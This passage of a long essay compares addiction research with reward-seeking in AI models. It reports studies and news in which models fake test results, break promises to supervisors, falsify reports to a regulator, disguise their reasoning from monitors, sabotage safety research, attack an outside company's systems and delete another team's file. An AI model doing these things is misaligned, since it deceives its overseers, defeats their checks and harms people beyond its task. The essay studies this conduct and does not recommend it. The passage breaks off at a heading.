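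Demand curves can predict choices. Kearns describes an experiment by Lindsay Schwartz and colleagues, who first gave rats heroin and saccharin separately. When each reward required one press, the rats took about 14 infusions of heroin and 50 portions of saccharin. If they chose between the two in the same proportions, heroin would make up 14 of every 64 choices, or 22 per cent. They actually chose heroin about 30 per cent of the time. When saccharin required 32 presses, the rats took only 6 portions, so heroin at one press should make up 14 of every 20 choices, or 70 per cent. Given that choice, the rats chose heroin about 70 per cent of the time.

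Most rats had therefore switched from preferring saccharin to preferring heroin, though the heroin had not changed. Even "preferring" is ambiguous here, because when saccharin required more presses, the rats still made more than 90 per cent of their presses on the saccharin lever.

The curves predict less well when one reward changes the value of the other. Two rewards are substitutes if the animal takes more of one when the price of the other rises, and complements if it wants them together, like pasta and sauce. In one experiment, cocaine and a companion were partial substitutes. A 10 per cent rise in the price of one increased consumption of the other by roughly 2 to 4 per cent. In other experiments, heroin and companionship had little effect on each other, while heroin and saccharin were complements. So giving an agent another reward won't necessarily reduce its drug use, and could increase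 it if the reward is a complement.

### Money against drugs

Carl Hart, a neuroscientist at Columbia University, offered a similar choice to people who regularly smoked crack cocaine. Participants lived on a hospital ward for several weeks. Each morning they smoked a sample dose without seeing its size. Several times later that day, they could choose between smoking that dose again and receiving $5, in cash or as a shop voucher, when they left the hospital. They usually chose crack when the dose was large, but often took the $5 when it was small. According to a 2013 profile in The New York Times, when Hart raised the alternative to $20, every user of crack or methamphetamine took the money.

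These choices are hard to reconcile with the idea that people with addictions will always take a drug that is in front of them, but they don't show that the participants could have stopped altogether. Money can also buy drugs, so someone who took the $20 may have been postponing a larger dose. The ward also lacked many of the cues that might have set off a craving at home.

Contingency management applies the same principle to treatment. Patients receive vouchers or small prizes when a urine test shows that they haven't used a drug. In a 1994 trial, Stephen Higgins and colleagues gave 40 people dependent on cocaine the same counselling, and for the first 12 weeks gave half of them vouchers for clean samples. The first clean sample earned $2.50, and each one after that earned $1.25 more than the last, with a $10 bonus for every three in a row. A patient who gave 36 clean samples could earn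 $997.50. A patient who used cocaine after 20 clean samples would lose a payment of $27.50 and earn only $2.50 for the next clean sample.

Seventy-five per cent of the patients who could earn vouchers completed the 24 weeks of treatment, compared with 40 per cent of the others. The voucher group's longest unbroken period without cocaine averaged 11.7 weeks, compared with 6.0 for the others. The effect seems to fade but not disappear when the rewards end. In 2021 Meredith Ginley and colleagues combined 23 trials and found that the odds of abstinence up to a year after treatment were 22 per cent higher with contingency management than with the comparison treatments.

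The vouchers were worth little compared with the wages, health and family life a person can lose to cocaine addiction. Perhaps they worked because they came soon, reliably and for each separate decision, whereas people rarely lose a job because of a single dose.

### When every choice is the better one

The psychologist Gene Heyman thinks this difference between a single dose and a long run of them is the key to addiction. Heyman (2013), in *Addiction and Choice*, builds on the matching law, which Richard Herrnstein discovered in experiments with pigeons. If an animal divides its time between two sources of reward, the division tends to match the rewards it gets from each:

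T₁ / T₂ = R₁ / R₂

Here T is the time spent on a source and R is the reward obtained from it. Rearranging gives R₁ / T₁ = R₂ / T₂, so each source yields the same reward per unit of time. *The active time model of concurrent choice* explains that an animal can reach this point just by moving toward whichever source currently has the higher rate of reward. Herrnstein called this process melioration.

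Melioration goes wrong when choosing one source of reward makes both less rewarding later. Suppose a man spends each evening either drinking or doing something else, such as seeing friends. On any given evening, drinking is worth 2 more than the alternative. But for each evening he drank in the last ten, tonight is worth 0.7 less whatever he does, because he is tired, short of money and on worse terms with his friends.

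| Drinking evenings in the last ten | Value of drinking tonight | Value of a sober evening | Average value if he keeps up this pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 8 | 8 |
| 5 | 6.5 | 4.5 | 5.5 |
| 10 | 3 | 1 | 3 |

If he compares only tonight's options, he will drink every night and end up with evenings worth 3 instead of 8. If he stops, his first three sober evenings are worth 1, 1.7 and 2.4, all less than the 3 he would have got by drinking. From the fourth they are worth more, and by the seventh he has made up the loss. The drug's value has fallen from 10 to 3 in this example, but he still prefers it tonight because the alternative has fallen to 1. *Melioration and addiction* (1996) says the key feature of the theory is that using less of the drug makes both the drug and ordinary activities more valuable.

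The drinker differs from Becker and Murphy's smoker, who considers the future harm of each dose before taking it. In *Melioration*, Herrnstein and Prelec (1991) argue that choices spread over time can be predictably bad by a person's own standards. In an experiment Heyman ran with Herrnstein, subjects shifted to matching even though it produced the lowest possible rate of reward. In *Utility Maximization and Melioration*, Herrnstein, Loewenstein and colleagues (1993) tested paid volunteers on tasks in which their recent choices affected how fast or how much they were paid. Heyman later found that current and former heavy drug users were more likely than other people to meliorate in such a task. But people who meliorate in the laboratory may not have worked out how their current choices affect their later pay, whereas most drinkers know that drinking causes harm later.

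A reinforcement-learning agent would make the drinker's mistake if its discount factor, gamma, were low enough. Each drink adds 2 to the agent's reward now and reduces it by 0.7 on each of the next ten evenings. With a gamma of 0.9 per evening, the discounted loss is 4.1, so an agent that learns correctly will abstain. With a gamma of 0.7, the loss is only 1.6, so the agent will drink. Even an agent with a high gamma could make the mistake if it had no record of its recent drinking, since it might never learn that last week's drinks made tonight worse.

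### Most people stop

If addiction depends on the alternatives, people should stop when their alternatives improve or the drug becomes more costly. The best-known case is American soldiers in Vietnam. The sociologist Lee Robins and colleagues interviewed about 900 enlisted men who returned in September 1971. Almost half had tried heroin or opium in Vietnam, and about one in five had become addicted. Of those who had been addicted there, only 5 per cent became addicted again within ten months of coming home, and 12 per cent within three years. Many of the others used heroin again without becoming addicted.

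Going home changed many things at once. Heroin became expensive and harder to find, the men had families and jobs, and the places where they had used it were thousands of miles away. The army also tested their urine before letting them fly home. The result fits a theory based on cues as well as one based on alternatives, but it counts against the idea that heroin addiction is usually permanent.

Surveys of the general population support the same conclusion. Robinson and Berridge cite one estimate that 25–40 per cent of people who try heroin become addicted, and another that under 4 per cent of people prescribed opioids for pain develop problematic use. Heyman analysed a survey of more than 42,000 Americans that asked people who had ever been dependent on a drug whether they still were. Half of those dependent on cocaine had stopped meeting the criteria within 4 years, compared with 6 years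 for cannabis and 16 for alcohol. The figures fit a constant recovery rate of about 16 per cent a year for cocaine, 11 per cent for cannabis and 4 per cent for alcohol.

Most people who recover do so without professional help. Only 16 per cent of those dependent at the time of the survey were in any kind of treatment, including self-help groups. People who quit often say they did so for money, to avoid arrest, or to regain the respect of their children or parents. People who are single, poorer or less educated, or who have other psychiatric problems, stay addicted longer. Until the mid-1970s, almost all studies followed people in treatment, often men with long arrest records and little work, who were among the least likely to stop. This helps explain why doctors came to see addiction as a chronic disease.

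Surveys can miss people who have died or who won't talk to researchers, and some of those who have recovered will relapse. Heyman argues that these errors are too small to change the overall result. He also infers from the constant rate of quitting that changes in the brain don't make quitting harder once a person is dependent. I find that less convincing, because a constant rate suggests at most that further years of use don't make quitting even harder. The changes that matter could already be complete when a person first becomes dependent.

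### Does a response to price rule out compulsion?

Heyman concludes that drug use in addiction is a choice, often a bad one, and not a compulsion. The philosopher Hanna Pickard also holds that most people with addictions can still refrain, and that many go on using because drugs relieve suffering and their lives offer little else. One can hold this view without blaming them. *Alternative Models of Addiction* (Pickard, Ahmed and Foddy, 2015) introduces a collection of articles meant to get beyond the choice between calling addiction a moral failure and a brain disease.

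Robinson and Berridge argue that a person can be under a motivational compulsion, which "distorts the mechanisms of choice and carries choice with it". They agree that addiction isn't compulsive in Aristotle's sense, in which a person is carried off as if by a wind and contributes nothing. Their example of motivational compulsion is starvation. A starving person dreams of food and finds it almost impossible to ignore, yet can still respond to threats and rewards, and may resist several times before giving in.

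Persistence despite punishment doesn't by itself show compulsion. The mice that accepted shocks to stimulate their dopamine neurons may have done so because they valued the reward highly or because they had no other. In *From concepts to treatment*, Vandaele says that animal research offers no satisfying evidence of a complete loss of control, and asks whether pressing the only lever available is a compulsion or just what one would expect. Rats also accept shocks for food, which few people would call compulsive. In *Random interval schedule of reinforcement influences punishment resistance for cocaine in rats*, males resisted punishment more for food than for cocaine, while females resisted about equally for both.

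Heyman wrote in 2013 that no published study had shown that the brain changes drugs produce cause compulsive drug use. He also pointed out that Lenoir's rats preferred saccharin even though cocaine had sensitized them. The mouse experiments, published five years later, weaken the first argument, because strengthening one connection in the brain was enough to make mice persist despite shocks. On the second, Robinson and Berridge report that when experimenters used a laser to stimulate a rat's amygdala each time it took sugar, the rat pursued sugar and ignored cocaine. When they paired the same stimulation with cocaine, the rat pursued cocaine and ignored sugar. The brain can therefore be made to strongly favour either reward, although laser stimulation affects it much more directly than a history of drug use does.

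The dispute is partly about what a response to price can prove. Such a response rules out Aristotle's wind and the hot mode in Bernheim and Rangel's model, at least on the occasions when the price made a difference, but it does not rule out motivational compulsion. The man outside his old bar, for example, values his promise to stay sober at 10 and a drink at 4, but his "wanting" for the drink has tripled to 12. A voucher worth 3 for staying out would raise the total for staying out to 13, and he would walk on. He would have responded to an incentive, yet without the voucher he would have gone in for a drink that he values at less than half as much as his promise.

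A man who values the drink at 12 on reflection would respond to the voucher in the same way. To tell the two men apart, researchers would need a separate measure of what each one values, such as what he would pay the day before, away from any cue, to keep himself out of the bar. Without such a measure, Robinson and Berridge's version of compulsion is hard to test, since it allows a person to resist, to give in and to respond to prices. *Relative expected value of drugs versus competing rewards* adds some evidence for Heyman's view. In all four relevant studies, people with more severe dependence were no less likely to cut back on a drug after it lost some of its value.

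### Why one test of temptation says little

Whether a learned agent keeps its commitments may also depend on what other rewards are available. Suppose an agent values honest reporting at 4 and can get a reward of 6 by faking a result. If it can solve the task honestly for a reward of 3, honesty is worth 4 + 3 = 7, so it reports the truth. If the task is impossible, honesty is worth only 4, so it fakes the result. An expected penalty of 3 would reduce the value of faking to 3, and the agent would be honest again. An evaluator could therefore judge an agent with the same values honest if all the test tasks were solvable, or dishonest if they were all impossible and faking carried no penalty.

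A better test would measure something like a demand curve. The evaluator would vary the reward for breaking the rule, the penalty for breaking it, and the reward for keeping it, and record how often the agent breaks the rule at each setting. An agent that weighs its options should break the rule less often as the penalty rises, whereas one acting on impulse should not. Even a gradual response would not show whether the agent was acting on its considered values or on something like the inflated "wanting" of the man outside the bar.

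The experiments with substitutes and complements suggest also measuring whether an alternative reward replaces what an agent would gain by breaking a rule. The alternative should protect the agent's commitment to the rule only if it does. For example, a coding agent that fakes test results to finish a task may keep faking them even if it is offered a more interesting task afterwards. If it can start the new task only once the tests pass, the offer gives it another reason to fake the results.

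## Does training make AI systems pursue reward itself?

A coding agent may fake test results because training rewarded faking so often that it became a fixed response. Or it may fake them to get a high score, because it believes its grader rewards finished tasks. If both kinds of agent came to believe that the grader rewarded honesty, the one with the fixed response would keep faking results, while the one seeking a high score would start reporting them truthfully. Researchers have argued since at least 2022 about which kind of agent training produces, and in 2026 they found a way to measure it.

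### Turner's argument

In 2022 the AI researcher Alex Turner argued that reinforcement learning doesn't usually produce agents whose main aim is reward. Suppose an engineer trains a robot by pressing a reward button each time it puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens whatever in the robot's network led to that success, such as a tendency to pick up things that look like rubbish. The robot may later learn what the button does. But training has strengthened its responses to rubbish, not a plan to press the button, so this knowledge gives it no reason to press. This resembles Byrnes's account of the first dose, in which someone who has never taken heroin can know that it is intensely rewarding and still not want it.

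Turner also argued that training selects for anything that always accompanies reward just as strongly as it selects for reward itself. He was answering the common argument that training must produce agents that want reward, because it selects the agents that get the most of it. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) mentions a program that earned reward for collecting a coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the game level. The program learned to run to the right instead of looking for the coin. Similarly, evolution favoured ancestors who left many descendants, but few people make having many descendants their main aim.

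Turner did expect agents to acquire a weaker, secondary desire for reward. His claim was that reward would not become their primary motive.

### What a language model already knows about reward

Turner's robot starts training without any idea of reward, but a language model has read about exams, grading and reinforcement learning before anyone trains it with rewards. Turner has since conceded that he overlooked this. If a model already has thoughts about reward, training can strengthen them. A model might also learn from its reading that clever AI systems seek reward, and then do the same.

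There is some evidence that training on text about reward hacking affects how often models do it. In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues trained models on documents that discussed a tendency of Claude, Anthropic's model, to reward hack but contained no demonstrations of it. The models then hacked more or less often, depending on the documents.

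In 2023 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith described a hypothetical model he called a "reward-on-the-episode seeker", which understands that it is in training and wants a high score on the current episode for its own sake. An episode is the stretch of activity that training scores as a unit, such as one coding task. Carlsmith contrasted this model with a schemer, which also tries to score well, but does so to gain power later, for instance by keeping training from changing its goals. The two would behave alike on most graded tasks. One proposed way to tell them apart is to offer a small reward for openly misbehaving. The reward seeker should take it, while the schemer should refuse, because being caught could lead to retraining.

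Modern training includes many kinds of task, which might favour Carlsmith's episode seeker. Every task has a grader, so working out what the grader rewards can raise an agent's score on all of them, whereas a habit of picking up rubbish doesn't help with a maths problem. Turner noted this possibility in 2022, but added that the same training also strengthens agents that simply do the tasks.

*Two notions of a goal*, which responds to Turner, distinguishes how feedback shapes an agent from how the agent chooses its actions. Both processes continue throughout a person's life, but only the choosing continues after a model's training has ended. A released model that still tries to please a grader may therefore be seeking a score that nobody is calculating.

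### Seeking reward without hacking, and hacking without seeking it

Reward-seeking and reward hacking are easy to confuse. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (Meinke, 2026) distinguishes them with four cases, three of which involve a model that must write code to pass a set of tests.

| | Hacks | Does not hack |
|---|---|---|
| **Seeks reward** | It sees that it could write the expected answers straight into the code, decides that this would score higher, and does it. | It sees the same trick, but expects a grader to catch it, and so does the work properly. |
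| **Does not seek reward** | The program in the boat race circles for bonus items without any concept of reward. | It solves the task as intended and never thinks about the score. |

Meinke, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, thinks today's models generally seek reward. He considers this more dangerous than the old kind of hack, because a competent reward-seeker behaves well under oversight but would misbehave once it expected graders to be absent, imperfect or easy to fool.

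Meinke's main example is from July 2026, when OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and benchmarks, apparently to cheat on tests they were taking. He argues that training surely never rewarded breaking into Hugging Face, so the models must have worked out for themselves that it would raise their scores.

That inference is weaker than it looks. According to *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), an overview from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, OpenAI's models had spent more than two months exploiting one of the company's internal systems. They first used it to pass messages to one another and later gained administrator control. OpenAI kept training them during this time, which Rogero says reinforced their search for exploits. The attack on Hugging Face could therefore have extended behavior that training had already strengthened, whether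 or not the models were thinking about reward.

### Two copies with opposite beliefs

To test whether a model is reward-seeking, researchers need to change what it believes about its grader and see whether its behaviour changes too. A capable model may suspect a trick if the prompt simply describes the grader, so Højmark and colleagues, from OpenAI and Apollo Research, trained models on made-up academic papers, news articles and textbooks that presented some claim about graders as true.

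One such belief would not be enough to show that a model is trying to please the grader. Suppose the documents imply that graders reward list comprehensions, a compact way to write a repeated operation in Python, over for-loops. A model that starts writing comprehensions may be trying to please the grader, but it may also have concluded that users like them, or reading about comprehensions may simply have made it more likely to use them.

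The researchers therefore set the grader against another authority, which was the user, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional EU law. They trained two copies of the same model. One copy learned that the grader prefers comprehensions and the leadership prefers for-loops, and the other copy learned the reverse. The measure is

grader gap = share of comprehensions when the grader favours them and the leadership opposes them − share of comprehensions when the grader opposes them and the leadership favours them

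Suppose the first copy writes comprehensions 70 per cent of the time and the second copy 30 per cent. The gap is +40 points, in the grader's favour. A model that followed the leadership to the same extent would have a gap of −40. A model that ignored both might write comprehensions 80 per cent of the time in both copies, for a gap of 0.

Højmark and colleagues applied this to several checkpoints (versions of a model saved at different points in training) from a run that used reinforcement learning to make OpenAI's o3 more capable, before any safety training. They tested three harmless choices of coding style, including whether to use single or double quotation marks. The grader gap tended to rise from early to late checkpoints, while the gaps between other authorities, such as the user and the leadership, stayed comparatively flat and close to zero. Training had made the model more responsive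 to graders in particular, rather than to authority in general.

### Promises and falsified reports

The researchers also tested honesty, because quotation marks have nothing to do with a model's commitments. This time the documents described situations in which finishing a task requires breaking a rule. One copy of the model learned that graders reward finishing by any means while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty, and the other learned the opposite. In the main test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then got a coding task it could complete only with that tool. The table shows the share of cases in which it broke its promise.

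| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

A second test, in which the model would suffer bad consequences unless it falsified reports to a regulator, gave the same pattern.

The documents alone can't explain the large gap, because the early checkpoint was also trained on them and changed much less. The later training hadn't simply made the model dishonest either, because the late checkpoint kept its promises more reliably than the early one when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty. An evaluator who saw only that condition would have concluded that training had improved the model's character.

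The late checkpoint's promises barely count as commitments in the sense used here. The carpenter skips a day with his brother for triple pay, but the late checkpoint didn't need a large extra reward to break its promise, because the promise had little effect on its choices. The difference between the checkpoints suggests that learning had changed how much the promise mattered, although even the early checkpoint broke it fairly often.

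### Does the grader gap measure reward-seeking?

Højmark and colleagues checked their measure on models with known tendencies, because nobody knows in advance how reward-seeking o3 is. Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had independently trained two models to reward hack. The average grader gap on comprehensions rose from 33 points in OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b to 86 in Redwood's version of it. For Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, the gap rose only from 2 to 15. Redwood had already judged that its Kimi model had absorbed the hacking less deeply.

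The researchers also trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, one to please the user, one to please the grader and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, each version's gaps favoured the authority it had learned to please, although the effect was smaller for the version trained to please the user.

Two hacking models are a small sample, but this is good evidence that the measure tracks something real. The unmodified gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI released to the public, also showed a 33-point leaning toward graders, so the leaning isn't confined to unfinished checkpoints.

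The result is compatible with some of what Turner said. Højmark and colleagues count a model as reward-seeking whether it wants a grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to something else, such as avoiding modification. Their "grader" can also be a test or a monitor unconnected to training. Turner's original claim was about agents that want the reward signal itself, as Olds's rats wanted the current. He cites an Anthropic experiment in which Claude almost never tampered with its own reward function, even after being led through increasingly serious kinds of gaming. A model may care a great deal about how a grader judges its work without caring about the number used to adjust its parameters. Meinke sometimes prefers the term "grader-sycophancy" for this reason.

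### The odd-number test

In one of OpenAI's tests, a user asked a late o3 checkpoint for a random odd number. The prompt also contained stray data describing a grader that rewarded even numbers. The model reasoned about the grader and answered 4.

*A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* explores a version of this test in which the hint favours odd numbers and following it goes against the instructions. The model followed the hint more and more often during capability training. The researchers then varied the prompt to find out why.

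- They changed the name of the field that contained the hint. The model increasingly followed hints about a "score" or "grade" as well as a "reward", but not hints about a "cost" or "loss". It was therefore not just copying whatever stood out.
- They wrote the hint in a programming language that is notoriously hard to read. The late checkpoint decoded it by reasoning alone and followed it.
- They said that following the hint would be misaligned and that they did not want it. The late checkpoint still sometimes followed it.
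- They said that some percentage of answers would be checked. The model responded somewhat to the percentage, but was willing to follow the hint even when a check was almost certain.
- They said that a person would review the model's reasoning if it broke the instructions. The late checkpoint still did so some of the time, often after persuading itself that the warning was a bluff.

This only partly resembles the mice that kept pressing a lever for dopamine despite electric shocks. The mice had felt the shocks, but the model had only read a warning, which it doubted and which named no penalty beyond the review. The model therefore did not persist under punishment. It also responded to the percentage of checks, which counts against anything like Bernheim and Rangel's hot mode, in which consequences don't affect choices.

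Threatening the score itself works better. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity tasks under three prompts. With the harshest prompt, which listed forbidden methods and warned that cheating would mean automatic failure, the cheating rate fell from 33.0 to 8.5 per cent. Eight models still cheated their way to a pass, and in four the prompt increased cheating. Models also searched the web less for solutions and probed the test's infrastructure more. Reward-seekers would be expected to cheat less overall under this threat, since they gain nothing from a failed test, but so would models that simply obey clear instructions.

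The researchers disagree about what kind of reward-seeker the late o3 checkpoint was. In a discussion of the odd-number test, one commenter argued that only something close to Carlsmith's episode seeker would follow such an obvious hint, since a schemer would avoid revealing itself. The reply was that the model's reasoning was too convoluted to classify, and that a schemer might reasonably expect that a toy test wouldn't lead to serious retraining. The released o3 followed the hint less often than the late checkpoint, but it is unclear how much later training removed the tendency and how much it only masked it.

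### From cheating to sabotage

A model that learns to cheat on some tasks in training may also misbehave on others. In November 2025, researchers at Anthropic reported that they had trained a model on documents about reward hacks, then gave it reinforcement learning on coding tasks from Anthropic's own training that were open to such hacks. Once the model was hacking successfully in more than 2 per cent of episodes, misbehaviour rose on all six of their evaluations. A comparison run used the same tasks but discouraged hacking.

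*Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2025) reports that the model went on to sabotage safety research, disrupt monitors, cooperate with hackers, frame colleagues and pretend to be aligned. None of these behaviours had earned it reward in the coding tasks. Rogero adds that further training with human feedback removed the misbehaviour from casual chats but not from more complex tasks.

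In this case, training changed values that had never conflicted with getting reward. Lying helps a drug user hide his drug use, but framing a colleague did not help the model pass a coding test. A plausible explanation is that the model took its cheating as evidence of what sort of agent it was. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable made the misbehaviour spread much less, which supports this explanation.

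A simpler kind of training can also spread cheating. *Supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises* describes models that learned from examples of cheating that did only minor harm. Their rate of successful hacking on tasks where it would do serious harm rose from 28 to 78 per cent. In another experiment, models learned to cheat only where there was no oversight, and their rate of evading oversight in order to cheat rose from 23 to 50 per cent. The tasks were artificial and similar in structure, so some of the increase may come from familiarity with the format.

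This spread does not always happen. The study of reward hacking in an "RL-only setting", discussed earlier with Che and Wu's payoff dashboard, found little change in general behaviour. Anthropic had first trained its model on documents about hacking, and Hu and colleagues' results suggest that such training can affect behaviour. That may explain the different results, but the experiments differ in other ways too.

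### When training favours cheating that nobody detects

Developers can add a penalty for cheating to the reward. *HACKTRACE* (2026) tested this with a small language model, Qwen3-8B, which learned to solve programming problems. The reward was

R − λψ

R is 1 if the program passes the visible tests and 0 if it fails. ψ is a monitor's score between 0 and 1 for how much the attempt looks like cheating, and λ is the strength of the penalty.

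An obvious cheat with a ψ of 1 gets a reward of 1 − λ, and an honest failure that raises no suspicion gets 0. With λ at 0.5, a cheat that the monitor has caught therefore gets 0.5, which is more than an honest failure gets. With λ at 1, both get 0. After 120 training steps with λ at 1, the model still cheated 30 to 39 per cent of the time, depending on the monitor. With λ at 0.5, it cheated 53 per cent of the time with one monitor and 81 per cent with another. Stronger penalties suppressed the cheating.

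But a strong penalty affects only what the monitor can see. Let h be the chance that an honest attempt passes. Cheating always passes the tests, let us suppose, so it earns more on average than honest work if

λψ < 1 − h

On a hard problem, with h at 0.2, honest work gets an average reward of 0.2. Under a strong penalty, with λ at 3, a crude cheat with a ψ of 0.9 gets 1 − 2.7 = −1.7, while a subtle cheat with a ψ of 0.1 gets 1 − 0.3 = 0.7. Training will eliminate the crude cheat and strengthen the subtle one if the model ever tries it. On an easy problem, with h at 0.95 and the same penalty, cheating gets more reward than honest work only if ψ is below about 0.017. The danger is therefore greatest where the work is hard and some form of cheating is hard to see.

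Rogero notes that developers can catch reward hacking by monitoring the reasoning a model writes before it answers. But when developers make the monitor's verdict part of the reward, some models have learned to disguise their reasoning and keep hacking.

Even a rule that an agent seems never to break may depend on such a calculation. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) analyses learners whose actions affect how many copies of themselves they leave. When violations harm the learner enough, the best strategy can look like a strict prohibition. But the learner keeps estimating how often the forbidden action would be rewarded, and drops the prohibition if the estimate passes a threshold.

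### How often do current models cheat?

Cheating was already common in 2025. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, describes models that exploited bugs in scoring code, although they disavowed such strategies when asked. METR also tried different instructions on one task. In the results, which Rogero reproduces, the model hacked 80 per cent of the time with the original prompt, 80 per cent when asked not to cheat, and 95 per cent when asked to use only methods that the task's designer probably intended.

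Rates of hacking were still high in parts of 2026. Rogero cites METR's finding that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to hack in about 80 per cent of its task attempts on an early version of a coding benchmark. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in July the UK's AI Security Institute found cheating on cybersecurity tasks in all five models it tested, and that most of them would not admit it when asked.

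Better news came in December, when a headline in Cawley (2026), *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, announced that the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic were far less likely to cheat. The finding comes from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests by the AI security company Gray Swan. Its reward hacking test gives agents ordinary tasks in 25 scenarios and reports the share of runs in which they cheated. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) explains that cheating includes tampering with the scorer and crossing a boundary that the agent should respect. For example, one agent that had to free up space in a shared file store deleted a large file that another team was still using.

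| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

The figures for the two Claude models come from a Taiwanese news report, *OpenAI與Anthropic新模型評測出爐 複雜任務作弊率大降至5%以下* (何, 2026). 何 adds that even low rates matter because agents may go through thousands of checks a day. A thousand runs would include about 41 with cheating at a rate of 4.1 per cent, and about 8 at 0.8 per cent.

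These figures compare different companies, so they don't show that cheating has fallen over time. They also can't be compared with METR's 80 per cent, which came from different and probably harder tasks. Rogero points out that models behaving well on standard tasks may start hacking again on harder versions, as one would expect if honest work competes with a shortcut.

There is some direct evidence of improvement. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model was significantly less likely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to take misaligned and potentially destructive actions, such as getting around controls. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious* counters that the largest improvements were in areas related to the Hugging Face attack, that more realistic tests still showed comparable misbehaviour, and that Astra may have recognised when it was being tested.

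### Why less cheating need not mean less reward-seeking

A smoker who doesn't light up on a long flight hasn't necessarily quit. A reward-seeking model may stop cheating for a similar reason. If developers build graders that catch more cheats, the model learns that cheating no longer earns reward. It then cheats less, perhaps almost never, but only its beliefs about graders have changed, and it would cheat again if it thought it could fool one.

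Suppose one model cheats in 2 per cent of cases, whether or not it expects a competent grader. Another cheats in 0.5 per cent of cases when it expects one and in 60 per cent when it doesn't. In a safety test where both expect a competent grader, the second model will cheat a quarter as often as the first and so look more trustworthy. But if the second model expects no competent grader in one in ten cases of ordinary use, it will cheat about 6.5 per cent of the time, more than three times as often as the first.

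It would also be a mistake to infer from a high cheating rate alone that a model pursues reward itself. The model may have learned a narrow trick, such as skipping any difficult test, without ever considering what its grader rewards. Developers could train it out of that trick, but the same training might only teach a reward-seeking model which tricks get caught.

There is less evidence about released models' motives than about their cheating. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity detected awareness of a grader in about 5 per cent of sampled training episodes. Anthropic also reported that a later model, Claude Fable 5, increasingly kept track of whether it could exploit its environment for reward, and that this could affect what it did. But a model can be aware of a grader without trying to please it. When Anthropic's researchers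 suppressed the internal signs of this awareness, behaviour changed mostly in superficial ways, such as showing fewer of the stylistic habits that graders reward.

A more direct test would measure the grader gap before and after safety training, on tasks such as the broken promise. If safety training had given the model a commitment of its own, it should keep its promise whatever it believed the grader rewarded, and the gap should shrink. If the model had only learned that graders punish cheating, it should break the promise again once new documents convinced it that they don't.

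## Will language models break their rules for something they strongly prefer?

A model could also break a promise to get something that no grader rewards, if it preferred that thing strongly enough. This would be closer to addiction, since people take heroin without anyone else rewarding them for it. In the Center for AI Safety's *AI Wellbeing* (2026), Richard Ren and colleagues created inputs that language models prefer to almost anything else, then tested what the models would do to get more of them.

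### Measuring what a model prefers

Ren's team put transcripts of two conversations into a model's context, formatted as if the model had taken part in both. In one, the user might share that they got into medical school, and in the other, ask for help with fraud. The researchers then asked the model which experience had made it "more happy / less sad", and repeated this with many pairs and 56 models.

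The researchers used the answers to estimate a mean score and a standard deviation for each experience. If one experience has a mean of 1 and another has a mean of 0, both with a standard deviation of 1, the model should choose the first about 76 per cent of the time. For Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, good personal news scored +2.30, and attempts to talk the model out of its safety rules scored −1.63, lower than conversations with a user in crisis.

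Larger models made more consistent choices. The researchers also asked models to rate their happiness from 1 to 7 after each conversation, and these ratings had an average correlation of 0.47 with the scores. In another test, models could end a conversation by calling a function, and they did so more often when its score was low. Williams (2026) notes in *Do bots feel bad?* that this link was much stronger in some models than in others. He also suggests an alternative explanation, that a model may have learned that certain topics are inappropriate, which could lead it both to end the conversation and to say that it felt sad.

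### Four unlabelled options

Ren and colleagues use the term "euphorics" for the inputs that models most strongly prefer. One euphoric text describes warm sunlight, the smell of fresh bread and the company of good friends. The euphoric images look like coloured static to people, but models describe them as kittens, smiling faces or gardens. According to *AI "Euphorics" Experiments* (2026), an online guide to the research, models ranked these images above at least 97 per cent of 644 written descriptions, which included "cancer is cured". An image made for one model had little or no effect on another.

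The researchers then let models choose repeatedly among four unlabelled options. One led to euphoric images, one to pleasant ordinary images, one to unpleasant ordinary images, and one to images designed to be as unwelcome as possible. Each model had to try every option once before it could choose freely. The guide gives these figures for 100 rounds, where random choice would give 25 per cent:

| Model | Share of choices that were euphoric |
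|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 VL 32B | 61% |
| Qwen 3 VL 32B | 78% |
| Qwen 2.5 VL 72B | 82% |

These figures come from a secondary account and may contain errors. To choose the euphoric option, the models gave up only the chance to see a less preferred image, much like a person who tries four flavours of ice cream and then keeps ordering the best one. An agent that always took its favourite would have chosen the euphoric option in nearly every round, so choosing it 61 to 82 per cent of the time does not indicate an unusually strong attraction. A newsletter from the Center for AI Safety nevertheless calls the result "addiction-like behavior", and Fortune (2026) goes further and describes human-like levels of addiction.

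The result is also partly a product of the study's design, because the researchers had made these images to win comparisons. The new finding is that the models learned from experience which option led to the images.

### A reward for an unsafe answer

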